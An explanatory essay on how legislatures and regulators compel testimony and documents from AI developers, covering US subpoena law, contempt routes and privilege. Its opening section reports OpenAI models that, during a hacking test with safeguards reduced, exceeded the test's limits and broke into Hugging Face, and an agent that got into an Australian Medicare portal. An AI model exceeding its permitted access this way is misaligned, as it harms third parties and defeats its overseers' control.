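# Compelled testimony and investigative powers in the oversight of AI developers

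## What investigative powers are and why AI oversight raises the question

Investigative powers are legal powers to obtain information from people and organisations that have not volunteered it. A parliamentary committee uses one when it orders a witness to appear, a regulator when it orders a company to produce its records, and the police when they search an office under a warrant. Courts give the parties in a lawsuit a similar power to demand relevant documents from each other. Governments have long relied on such powers in industries where companies' own files hold most of the evidence about whether their products are safe.

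AI has become one of those industries. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone can try a model once it is on sale, but outsiders don't see what the developer learned while building it, or what it keeps for its own use, unless the company publishes it, an employee passes it on or an authority compels its release. Two incidents in mid-2026 illustrate this.

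### Two incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.) Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind it. On 21 July, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said the models were its own. OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. They went outside the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable, unreleased model, which OpenAI described a week later as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. By 27 August OpenAI had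 published a report on the incident, and *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) described the report for the security press.

The second incident happened before the first but became public after it. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This is a public portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

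The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), they show that OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the email the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 24 September. The tabled documents and OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), date the intrusion to June, although ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July.

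OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

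Hugging Face had caught the intruder and gone public, and OpenAI's account followed within five days. The Australian agencies had noticed nothing, and OpenAI's notice took 83 days. Developers may disclose faster when someone outside already holds part of the evidence, but two cases are too few to establish this, and OpenAI says its own security team had also spotted the Hugging Face activity. Still, nobody in Australia could have asked about an event they didn't know had happened, and any system of oversight that begins with a question has this weakness.

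### What stays inside a frontier developer

Outsiders know least about unreleased models. The public learned about OpenAI's prototype because it was involved in a break-in. If the test had gone as planned, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to mention the model.

Internal test results are a little more visible, since developers publish some of them. Governments are often most interested in results from tests like the one in July, in which the developer removes safeguards to measure the most a model can do. These results show how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed or someone stole it. Customers who use the finished product with its safeguards on cannot reproduce them.

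Incident logs are machine-made records of what models did during training and testing. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Only the developer holds such records, and at that scale even the developer may not know what they contain until it searches them.

Safety decisions leave less evidence. In its July post, OpenAI said it had run the test without its usual protections to measure the models' full ability, but it did not say who had approved the choice or whether anyone had objected. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been off during earlier OpenAI tests. Presumably someone decided that too, and an investigator would want to know who, on what advice, and what they knew of the risk.

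### What developers disclose by choice

AI developers disclose a good deal without being compelled. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the protections it added. They also answer letters from legislators and report some incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, set out a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which the company's models behaved in ways it had not intended, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. California and the European Union now require developers to publish or file some such material, though the developer still drafts it.

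Testing agreements go further, because they let a government examine models directly. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 the US body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Government testers can find things that a system card omits and check a developer's claims against their own results. OpenAI cited a British evaluation that found GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to sustain long and complex hacking operations.

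The agreements are voluntary, however. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, so the developer has a say in which models the testers see, for how long and with which safeguards removed. An arrangement built around public releases may also miss a model the developer never plans to release. The July prototype was such a model, and OpenAI mentions no government test of it in its post.

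Outside reviewers whom the developer engages are in a similar position. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, along with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR and Redwood were to publish the terms of their engagement with their findings. This is better than keeping the terms secret, because readers can see what the reviewers had no access to, but the reviewers still have to agree with OpenAI on what they may examine.

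In each of these channels, the developer largely decides what to leave out. A developer has good reasons to withhold details that would help hackers or expose customers' data, and commercial reasons to withhold much else. But an outsider cannot tell these reasons apart from a wish to avoid embarrassment. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments from frontier developers were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.

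### The ladder of compulsion

Between a polite request and a search warrant lie several steps, which differ in what happens to someone who refuses.

| Step | What it is | Who can use it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | A request to appear or to meet | Usually a legislative committee, but anyone may ask | Bad publicity |
| Written questions | A letter asking for answers, often by a set date | Individual legislators, committees, regulators | Bad publicity |
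| Threat of subpoena | A warning that a binding order may follow | A committee or regulator able to issue one | Nothing in law until the order arrives |
| Binding order | A subpoena, a regulator's information demand or a court's order to produce evidence | Legislatures, regulators, prosecutors, and civil litigants under a court's rules | Exposure to a penalty |
| Penalty | A fine, a finding of contempt or imprisonment | Mostly courts; some regulators can fine, and some legislatures can punish contempt themselves | Heavier penalties |
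| Search or inspection | Officials enter the premises and examine or take material | Police and prosecutors, usually with a warrant; some regulators; rarely a legislature | Entry by force, or a charge of obstruction |

The legal duty to comply begins at the binding order. News reports obscure this when they use "summons" for everything above that row in the table. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not attend an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). The senators had invited them, and they were free to decline. The letters that House Democrats sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in August were also not binding. Some laws, however, make it compulsory to answer a regulator's written questions, and the letter is then an information demand, whatever its tone.

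Each holder of a binding power also needs legal grounds to use it. A prosecutor needs a suspected crime. Albanese said that the Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, a question that can lead to warrants. A regulator can act only within the subject its statute covers, so a privacy regulator may have strong powers but no authority over a model's hacking ability. A civil litigant needs a claim. A company in Hugging Face's position might sue and ask the court for the developer's logs, though in July Hugging Face chose to investigate jointly with OpenAI. Legislatures can usually inquire into almost anything they might legislate on, but they often depend on courts or prosecutors to punish a refusal to comply.

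Investigators do not have to start with the mildest power and work up. A search works best as a surprise, because a company that has already received letters from investigators has had time to hide or destroy records. If investigators cannot conduct a search, they can partly address this risk with a preservation demand, a notice telling a person or company not to destroy material that an investigation may need. They can send one before deciding what else to do.

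### Four kinds of evidence

The powers also differ in the evidence they can obtain. Testimony, meaning a person's answers to questions, suits matters that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager overruled an objection. It also lets the questioner follow up a vague reply. But it is limited by the witness's knowledge, memory and candour. A chief executive, for example, may know nothing about a particular test.

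Documents include emails, minutes, policies and drafts. People mostly write them before they know an investigator will read them, which makes them harder to shape afterwards. The tabled Australian papers show to the minute when OpenAI's email arrived and when somebody opened it. But they came from the government's side of the correspondence, so they cannot show what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another between 12 August and 10 September.

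Data here means the records that machines produce, such as logs of a model's actions. These records can establish what happened when no human was watching, but they can also be useless without further context. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in but still could not say which model had carried them out. OpenAI held the information that linked the events to a model. Similarly, ABC News reported that Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

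Direct testing means running the model and watching what it does. It is the only kind of evidence that does not depend on what the developer chose to record, and investigators can use it to study future behaviour, which no log contains. But they need the right version of the model in the right conditions. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol as customers use it would reveal little about the same model with its safeguards reduced, and nothing about the prototype. OpenAI encrypted the prototype instead of deleting it, so it could still be tested if anyone had the authority to require it.

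### Four tests of effectiveness

Holding a power is different from getting results with it. Four questions help to tell whether a power works.

An investigative power needs to reach whoever knows the answer or controls the records. At a frontier developer, this may be an engineer who read the logs, though the company would prefer to send an executive who has only been briefed. The person with the answer, or the server holding the records, may also be in another country, beyond the investigating body's legal reach.

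Penalties for lying do more to make compelled information true than to make it complete. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review to date had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face break-in. The Medicare intrusion had happened more than five weeks earlier, but the tabled papers show only that OpenAI had documented it by 12 August. The July statement may have been honest, but a reader who took it for a full account of what the models had done would have been misled. An investigator who obtained the same statement under oath would have been no better off without an order to search the logs.

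*Does it do so in time?* The deadline may be the release of a model, the deletion of a log or the next incident. The Medicare chronology shows that whether a power helps depends on where the delay arises. Up to 54 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's internal record of it, and for most or all of that time a demand for existing reports would have found nothing. OpenAI sent its email 29 days later, a delay that a legal duty to report promptly could have shortened. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, which no power over OpenAI would have changed.

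An investigative power can be judged by whether it leads to action, such as a prosecution, a new rule, a delayed release or a change in how a company runs its tests. But it is hard to tell how much of the action is due to the power. The Medicare intrusion led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027, but all of this began with an email that OpenAI sent without being ordered to. Before crediting a power with a result, one has to ask whether the information would have come out anyway, and how much later.

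## How the US Congress compels testimony and documents

The US Constitution does not expressly give Congress the power to investigate. Courts have inferred that power from Congress's power to legislate, and for about a century they have upheld congressional subpoenas on that basis. The Supreme Court has explained that without them Congress would be "shooting in the dark" (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026).

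### Who may issue a subpoena

Congress investigates through committees. Each chamber's rules assign every standing committee a range of subjects, and a committee can investigate only within that range or under a special resolution of the chamber. AI falls under several committees. The House science committee covers research and technical standards, the commerce committees cover consumer products, and the House Oversight Committee can investigate almost anything the federal government is involved in. More than one committee may therefore contact a frontier developer about the same incident.

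Under House rules, a committee can issue a subpoena by majority vote or delegate the decision to its chair. Most House committees delegate it, so a single member of the majority party can compel a witness. Senate committees set their own rules, and many, including the Judiciary Committee, require either a vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The Senate's main investigative body, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lets its chair act alone after giving notice. In 2025 senators gave the same power to the Republican chair of its parent committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to Jenner & Block's *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*.

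Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, noted that the House Democrats who signed letters in August could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The minority can still win a committee vote if enough majority members join it. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee voted for a Democratic motion to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which passed. A statute also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from federal agencies. It does not apply to companies directly, but Bloomberg Law warned them that Democrats might use it to seek documents that companies had already given to the executive branch.

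### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will chair every committee in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January. Unanswered House subpoenas will lapse with the old Congress, because the House treats each Congress as a new body, and a chair who wants the same material will have to request it again. New subpoenas are unlikely on the first day, since the House must adopt its rules and fill its committees before anyone can sign one. When the House last changed hands, in January 2023, the new Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed five technology companies on 15 February.

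Democrats have said much about whom they will pursue. *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) reports warnings to officials in charge of immigration enforcement and a post reading "LAWYER UP" from Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair House Oversight. Richard Blumenthal, the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said before the election that companies "would have to answer" his letters if he were chairman, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny*.

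Lawmakers' firmest promises to investigate technology concern the chip company Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of what lawmakers have said they will investigate. Its entries for 22 and 23 November are all about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, already faced a transcribed interview with three House committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Nvidia's executives and board still owed Congress answers about export controls.

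None of these promises concerns how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models, though that may change. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists the testing of AI models and "frontier model deployment decisions" among the subjects that interest both parties. But committees have limited staff, and AI safety will compete for their time with other AI questions and with immigration. In its client alert *No Matter Who Wins, Telecom, Media, and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, the law firm Wiley expects Democrats to make data centres, and their effect on electricity bills, a central part of their oversight.

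AI developers may also receive subpoenas in inquiries into the administration. King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here* predicts that committees will turn to private companies when federal agencies refuse to give them information. One such inquiry could follow from a letter that House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) released on 28 October, which asked President Trump whether he had sought advice on official business from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The letter asserted that any official prompts to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude or other chatbots, and the answers, belong to the United States and must by law be preserved. If the White House will not produce those records, a committee could seek them from the companies that run the chatbots, which may have copies.

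Some Democrats have already begun to protect evidence. On 12 November Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member of the House science committee, sent more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies demands to preserve it. She warned that ignoring the demands "may be interpreted as the deliberate obstruction of Congress's power of inquiry", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). Political Wire's *Democrats Put Targets On Notice* (2026) quotes a New York Times count showing that congressional Democrats have sent such warnings to more than 60 recipients.

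A ranking member cannot punish anyone for ignoring her letter. The letter still matters because federal law makes it a crime to corruptly destroy records to keep them out of an official proceeding, even one that has not yet begun. A company that deletes files after receiving the letter will find it hard to argue that it did not expect an inquiry.

### Service, negotiation and objections

Once a chair has signed a subpoena, someone has to deliver it. A company's lawyers normally agree to accept it on their client's behalf, but a company can refuse. In late 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the heads of five social media companies to testify at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok agreed to come. After weeks of negotiation, the committee subpoenaed Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord.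 X and Discord refused to accept the subpoenas for their chief executives, so the committee asked the US Marshals Service to serve the two executives in person.

All five executives testified on 31 January 2024, about ten weeks after the committee announced the subpoenas, which are often called the 2024 subpoenas after the hearing. The committee's Democratic chair, Dick Durbin, and its senior Republican, Lindsey Graham, had acted together, so the executives had no friendly faction to wait for. As this episode shows, serving a subpoena can be awkward even when the witness lives in the United States, and it is harder when the witness is abroad.

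Obtaining documents usually takes longer than having a witness appear once. A subpoena may demand "all communications" on a subject, which at a large company could cover millions of messages. The company's lawyers will offer to search certain employees' files for certain dates and keywords, and deliver the results in batches. Committee staff often accept, because they prefer a partial delivery next month to a complete one after a lawsuit. But this lets the company shape the search. If the list of employees omits an engineer who read the relevant logs, the committee may never learn that her messages exist.

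A recipient can object that the request is too broad, lies outside the committee's subject or covers privileged material. The chair rules on the objections and can order compliance by a new date. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) advises companies that how they raised objections and dealt with the committee may count in a later contempt case. Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser whom the House held in contempt in 2022, is an example of what to avoid. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit upholds Trump adviser Peter Navarro's contempt conviction* reports that he refused to comply before he had seen the subpoena, which covered matters he had already discussed in a book and on a podcast.

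Testimony often begins in private. A transcribed interview is voluntary and the witness can leave at any point, though lying in one is a crime. A deposition is compulsory and under oath. In the House, a private witness can bring no more than two personal lawyers.

The case of Leon Black, an investor who paid Epstein more than $100 million, went through every stage in about three months. In June 2026 Black attended a voluntary interview with House Oversight but walked out before it ended. The committee subpoenaed him for a deposition and for his nondisclosure agreements. On 3 September, the day of the deposition, he sued the committee instead of appearing and called its inquiry a "public fishing expedition", according to NPR's *Leon Black defies subpoena to testify in Epstein inquiry* (2026). On 16 September the House voted unanimously to hold him in contempt, according to CBS News' *House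 votes unanimously to hold Epstein business associate Leon Black in contempt* (2026).

### The legal tests

Five Supreme Court decisions set most of the limits on what a committee can demand. The first, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), arose from a corruption scandal. In 1924 a Senate committee was investigating why Harry Daugherty, the former attorney general, had failed to prosecute certain crimes. When his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, ignored the committee's subpoena, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court upheld the arrest, reasoning that Congress cannot legislate well without information and that people who hold it often will not volunteer it. The Senate did not have to name a bill it was considering, as long as Congress could legislate on the subject.

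*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a trade union organiser, told a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party and answered questions about people he believed were still members, but refused to name those he thought had left. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the subcommittee had never made clear what it was investigating or how the questions related to it. A witness who risks prison for refusing to answer a question must be able to tell whether it is pertinent. The Court added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

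Two years later, *Barenblatt v. United States* showed that this sentence might give a witness little protection. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former psychology instructor, refused to tell the same committee whether he was or had been a Communist. He relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority weighed his interest against the government's and found the government's greater. It also declined to examine the committee's motives, so long as Congress was acting within its powers.

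*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) decided when someone can challenge a congressional subpoena. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses and supported anti-war newspapers near military bases. Fearing exposure of its donors, the group sued to block the subpoena. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. A company that thinks a subpoena is unlawful therefore cannot normally sue the committee first. It has to refuse to comply, then make its argument when Congress tries to punish or compel it. Black's lawsuit faces this obstacle. Although the servicemen's group lost, its suit delayed the subcommittee for five years.

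In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's accountants and banks for his financial papers, and he sued to stop those firms from complying. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to weigh four things, among them whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena was broader than it needed to be. This stricter test protects presidents, so an AI developer could not use it. But the Court also restated that every congressional subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, and that a committee cannot use one to conduct a criminal investigation or put someone on trial.

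A frontier developer would struggle to defeat a well-drafted subpoena on these grounds. Congress could clearly legislate on how companies test AI models, and a committee that wanted the records of OpenAI's July test could explain their relevance in a paragraph. If the chair announced that the aim was to prove a company guilty of hacking, or to shame its chief executive, the company's lawyers could use that statement to challenge the subpoena, but after *Barenblatt* the challenge would probably fail.

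### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

Congress can respond to a refusal by seeking a prosecution, by suing or by making the arrest itself.

| Route | Who has to act | What the witness faces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | Committee, full chamber, then the Justice Department | Up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 | The Justice Department may decline, and a conviction yields no documents |
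| Civil enforcement | Full Senate, or the House or its leadership group, then a federal court | A court order, then escalating fines or detention until compliance | Appeals take months or years; the House's right to sue is unsettled |
| Inherent contempt | The chamber alone, through its sergeant-at-arms | Arrest and detention until compliance | Nobody has used it since the 1930s |

Section 192 of Title 2 of the US Code makes it criminal contempt to defy a congressional subpoena or refuse to answer a pertinent question. Under section 194, the committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and the presiding officer certifies the case to the US attorney in Washington, "whose duty it shall be" to put it before a grand jury. Honest error is a weak defence, because the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has held for decades that a deliberate refusal is enough, even if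 the witness was following a lawyer's advice.

The threat of contempt charges often secures testimony before a case reaches court. On 21 January 2026, the House Oversight Committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had declined to testify about Jeffrey Epstein. Nine Democrats supported the recommendation against the former president, according to Axios' *House Oversight holds Clintons in contempt of Congress in Epstein probe* (2026). The Clintons then agreed to recorded depositions, and the matter never reached the House floor.

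If the witness still refuses to comply, prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which has never accepted that section 194 requires it to prosecute. During the Biden administration, the House referred four former Trump aides for contempt in a committee's investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The department charged Steve Bannon and Navarro but declined to charge Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino. Juries convicted Bannon in 2022 and Navarro in 2023, and each served four months in prison. Neither testified to the committee, which had closed before either man went to prison.

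In February 2026 the Justice Department reversed its position and asked a court to dismiss Bannon's case, which he had taken to the Supreme Court. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Moves to Void Bannon's Contempt of Congress Conviction* (2026) noted that this might prevent the justices from weakening the contempt statute. In April the Supreme Court set aside the ruling that had upheld the conviction. Fortune (2026) called the expected dismissal "largely symbolic" because Bannon had already served his sentence.

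The department stopped defending Navarro's conviction too, but the DC Circuit upheld it anyway on 21 July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026), the court ruled that only the president or an authorised representative can invoke executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret. A witness's mistaken belief that the president has done so is no excuse. The same rule would presumably prevent an AI developer that had done confidential work for the government from withholding the correspondence on its own initiative. The full appeals court has declined to rehear the case, so Navarro's next step is the Supreme Court (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court denies Peter Navarro bid to rehear contempt challenge*).

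This leaves Democratic chairs in a weak position for 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), the Trump administration's Justice Department may be less likely to prosecute on a Democratic chair's referral. Gooding reported that a White House official reminded Democrats after the election that the administration still controls the federal government. Black's case is a different test because a Republican-led House sent it. In September, NPR's *Committee investigating Epstein holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress* (2026) reported that the decision to prosecute lay with the department. Two associates of former Democratic congresswoman Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick are in a similar position. The House held them in contempt on 1 September for failing to cooperate with an investigation, according to Roll Call's *House finds Cherfilus-McCormick associates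 in contempt* (2026).

An executive who defies a subpoena in 2027 could still be prosecuted after a friendly administration leaves office, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt charge and the next president takes office in January 2029. That risk may worry the executive, but it does little to help a committee that wants to see test results before a model's release.

Section 1365 of Title 28 lets the Senate enforce a subpoena through a civil case, without a prosecutor. The full Senate passes a resolution, its own lawyers apply to the federal district court in Washington, and the court can order compliance. Anyone who still refuses is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose fines that grow each day or detain a person until the documents arrive. The statute excludes most disputes with executive officials, but this exclusion does not affect cases against companies.

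Unlike the Senate, the House has no statute authorizing it to sue to enforce its subpoenas. It sues under its general constitutional powers, and courts have disagreed on whether it can. In April 2019, the new Democratic majority in the House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and it sued in August. A panel of the DC Circuit ruled in 2020 that the House had no right to sue without a statute. The parties later settled, the ruling was vacated, and McGahn gave an interview in June 2021, after the administration he had served had left office. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* warns that such delay may make lawsuits against executive officials inadequate. A House suit against an AI developer might go faster because a private company cannot raise the same separation-of-powers arguments, but the developer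 could still dispute the House's right to sue. If a fight over documents is likely, it would be better for a Senate committee to issue the subpoena.

The oldest method is inherent contempt, in which the chamber arrests the witness, holds its own trial and detains anyone it finds in contempt. Mally Daugherty was arrested under this power. The chamber needs neither prosecutors nor a judge's permission, although a detained witness can ask a court for release. The Senate last used the power in the 1930s, against William MacCracken, a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his office. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2019) discusses proposals to revive it through new internal rules, and some members have suggested fines in place of detention. In July 2024 the House narrowly rejected a resolution to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day. A chamber may yet use inherent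 contempt against a private executive, but nobody planning an investigation should count on this.

### From subpoena to documents in the Backpage case

*Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* is the best guide to how a determined company resists a congressional investigation. The case concerned Backpage, a classified advertising website where many of the ads in the adult section were for prostitution. The subcommittee wanted to know how the company screened ads and whether it was knowingly helping people who sold children for sex, and the answer was in the company's internal messages.

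The subcommittee issued its first subpoena on 7 July 2015, and Backpage objected. On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and sent a shorter one to Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, with eight requests instead of more than forty. Ferrer handed over a little material and claimed that the First Amendment protected the rest as editorial judgment. In November the subcommittee overruled him and set a new deadline. He missed it and did not attend a hearing on 19 November.

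On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Ferrer, the first time it had authorised such a case in more than twenty years. Its lawyers applied to the court on 29 March, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the subcommittee on 5 August. She found that its inquiry into sex trafficking had a valid purpose, that the requests were pertinent and that the First Amendment gave Ferrer no general right to withhold the records. Ferrer asked the appeals court and then the Supreme Court to suspend her order. Chief Justice John Roberts granted a short pause, but on 13 September the Court refused a longer one. The subcommittee received hundreds of thousands of pages that autumn.

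Backpage exhausted its attempts to avoid producing the documents about fourteen months after the first subpoena. More than half of that time passed before the Senate went to court, while the subcommittee narrowed its requests, answered objections and secured a floor vote. The litigation was quick, taking less than six months. A chair who expected refusal could shorten the period before litigation by starting with a narrow subpoena, but probably couldn't shorten the litigation.

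The documents included messages that Backpage would not have disclosed voluntarily. They showed that its staff had deleted words suggesting a child was for sale and then published the advertisements anyway. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, and Backpage closed its adult section the same day. Ferrer pleaded guilty to federal charges in April 2018.

The case has limited value as precedent. In May 2017 the DC Circuit declared the appeal moot, because the subcommittee had its documents and had finished its work, and vacated the lower court's orders. Later judges may find Collyer's reasoning persuasive but need not follow it. The Senate vote was also unanimous, and no senator wanted to defend Backpage. A frontier developer with supporters in both parties might never face such a vote. Over fourteen months, a developer may also release several new models and delete the logs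 of the one under investigation, unless a preservation demand prevents the deletion.

### What a witness can withhold

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, whether before Congress or in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1906 that companies have no such right, and in 1988 that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally. In an inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI engineer who feared charges under computer crime law could decline to answer questions, but OpenAI could not withhold the logs or the engineer's work emails by claiming a right against self-incrimination.

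Congress can also override an individual's refusal by obtaining an immunity order from a court. A committee needs a vote of two thirds of its full membership to request one, while a request for testimony before the full House or Senate needs a simple majority vote in that chamber. Congress must give the attorney general ten days' notice, and the attorney general can have the order delayed by up to twenty more days but cannot veto it. Once the court issues the order, the witness must answer, and prosecutors cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness except in a case for lying. Few committees have a two-thirds majority from one party, so Democratic chairs in 2027 will usually need Republican votes.

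Granting a witness immunity can make them much harder to prosecute later. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but the appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial, and prosecutors dropped the case. A committee investigating an AI accident would have to decide whether a witness's explanation mattered more than the chance of convicting that witness. It may well matter more when the witness is an engineer who knows why a safeguard was off.

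The protection of lawyers' advice is less settled. Committees long maintained that attorney–client privilege, which developed in the courts, did not bind them and that they respected it as a courtesy. In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court assumed that witnesses keep such privileges, and Baker McKenzie reads the Navarro ruling as confirming it. This could matter a great deal for AI developers, because a company that has its lawyers direct an investigation after an incident may later claim privilege over the findings. A committee could still subpoena the underlying logs and emails, since sending a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged, but it would have to reconstruct what the company had already worked out. A claim can also come too late, as when Ferrer raised attorney–client privilege only after losing in court and Judge Collyer rejected it.

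Neither trade secrecy nor a private promise of confidentiality gives a company an automatic right to refuse. A committee can demand a company's most valuable technical information, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits if they publish it in a report or read it out at a hearing. Developers have a serious practical objection, which is that a congressional office is a poor place to keep instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, or the model itself, and a leak could do more damage than the conduct under investigation. Committees can address this by reading sensitive records at the company's premises or taking testimony in closed session, but they have to negotiate such terms, and the developer can use the negotiation to delay.

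### The charge of partisanship

A chair who can subpoena alone can also use the power to punish opponents or please supporters. Critics of the House Judiciary Committee say that its chair, Jim Jordan, has done this since 2023. In February of that year, he issued his first subpoenas to technology companies, demanding that the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft hand over communications with the Biden administration about removing content from online platforms. In February 2025, he subpoenaed eight companies about foreign governments' rules on online speech.

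By then the inquiry had reached AI. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, asking for communications that might show whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. The letters were non-binding requests for documents by 27 March, although Nguyen's *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke* called them subpoenas. Companies still had more reason to worry about them than about the same letters from the minority, because Jordan, as chair, could quickly issue subpoenas.

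Critics argue that the committee reached its conclusion before investigating and that complying with its demands is burdensome. Academic researchers who studied online falsehoods also received demands, and some said the legal bills and publicity drove people out of the field. If a company expects a subpoena whenever its chatbot offends the majority party, it may adjust the chatbot, and the committee would then be exerting the kind of government pressure on speech that it set out to expose.

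The committee's defenders can fairly reply that when officials pressure a company in private, the evidence is in emails that neither side wants to publish, and a committee of the opposing party may be the only body both able and willing to get them. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that the administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove material about Covid-19 and that the pressure was wrong. Two months earlier the Supreme Court had dismissed a lawsuit over similar claims because the people suing could not show that the government had caused their injury, so it never decided whether the pressure was unlawful. Whatever Jordan's motives, this was a legitimate subject for Congress.

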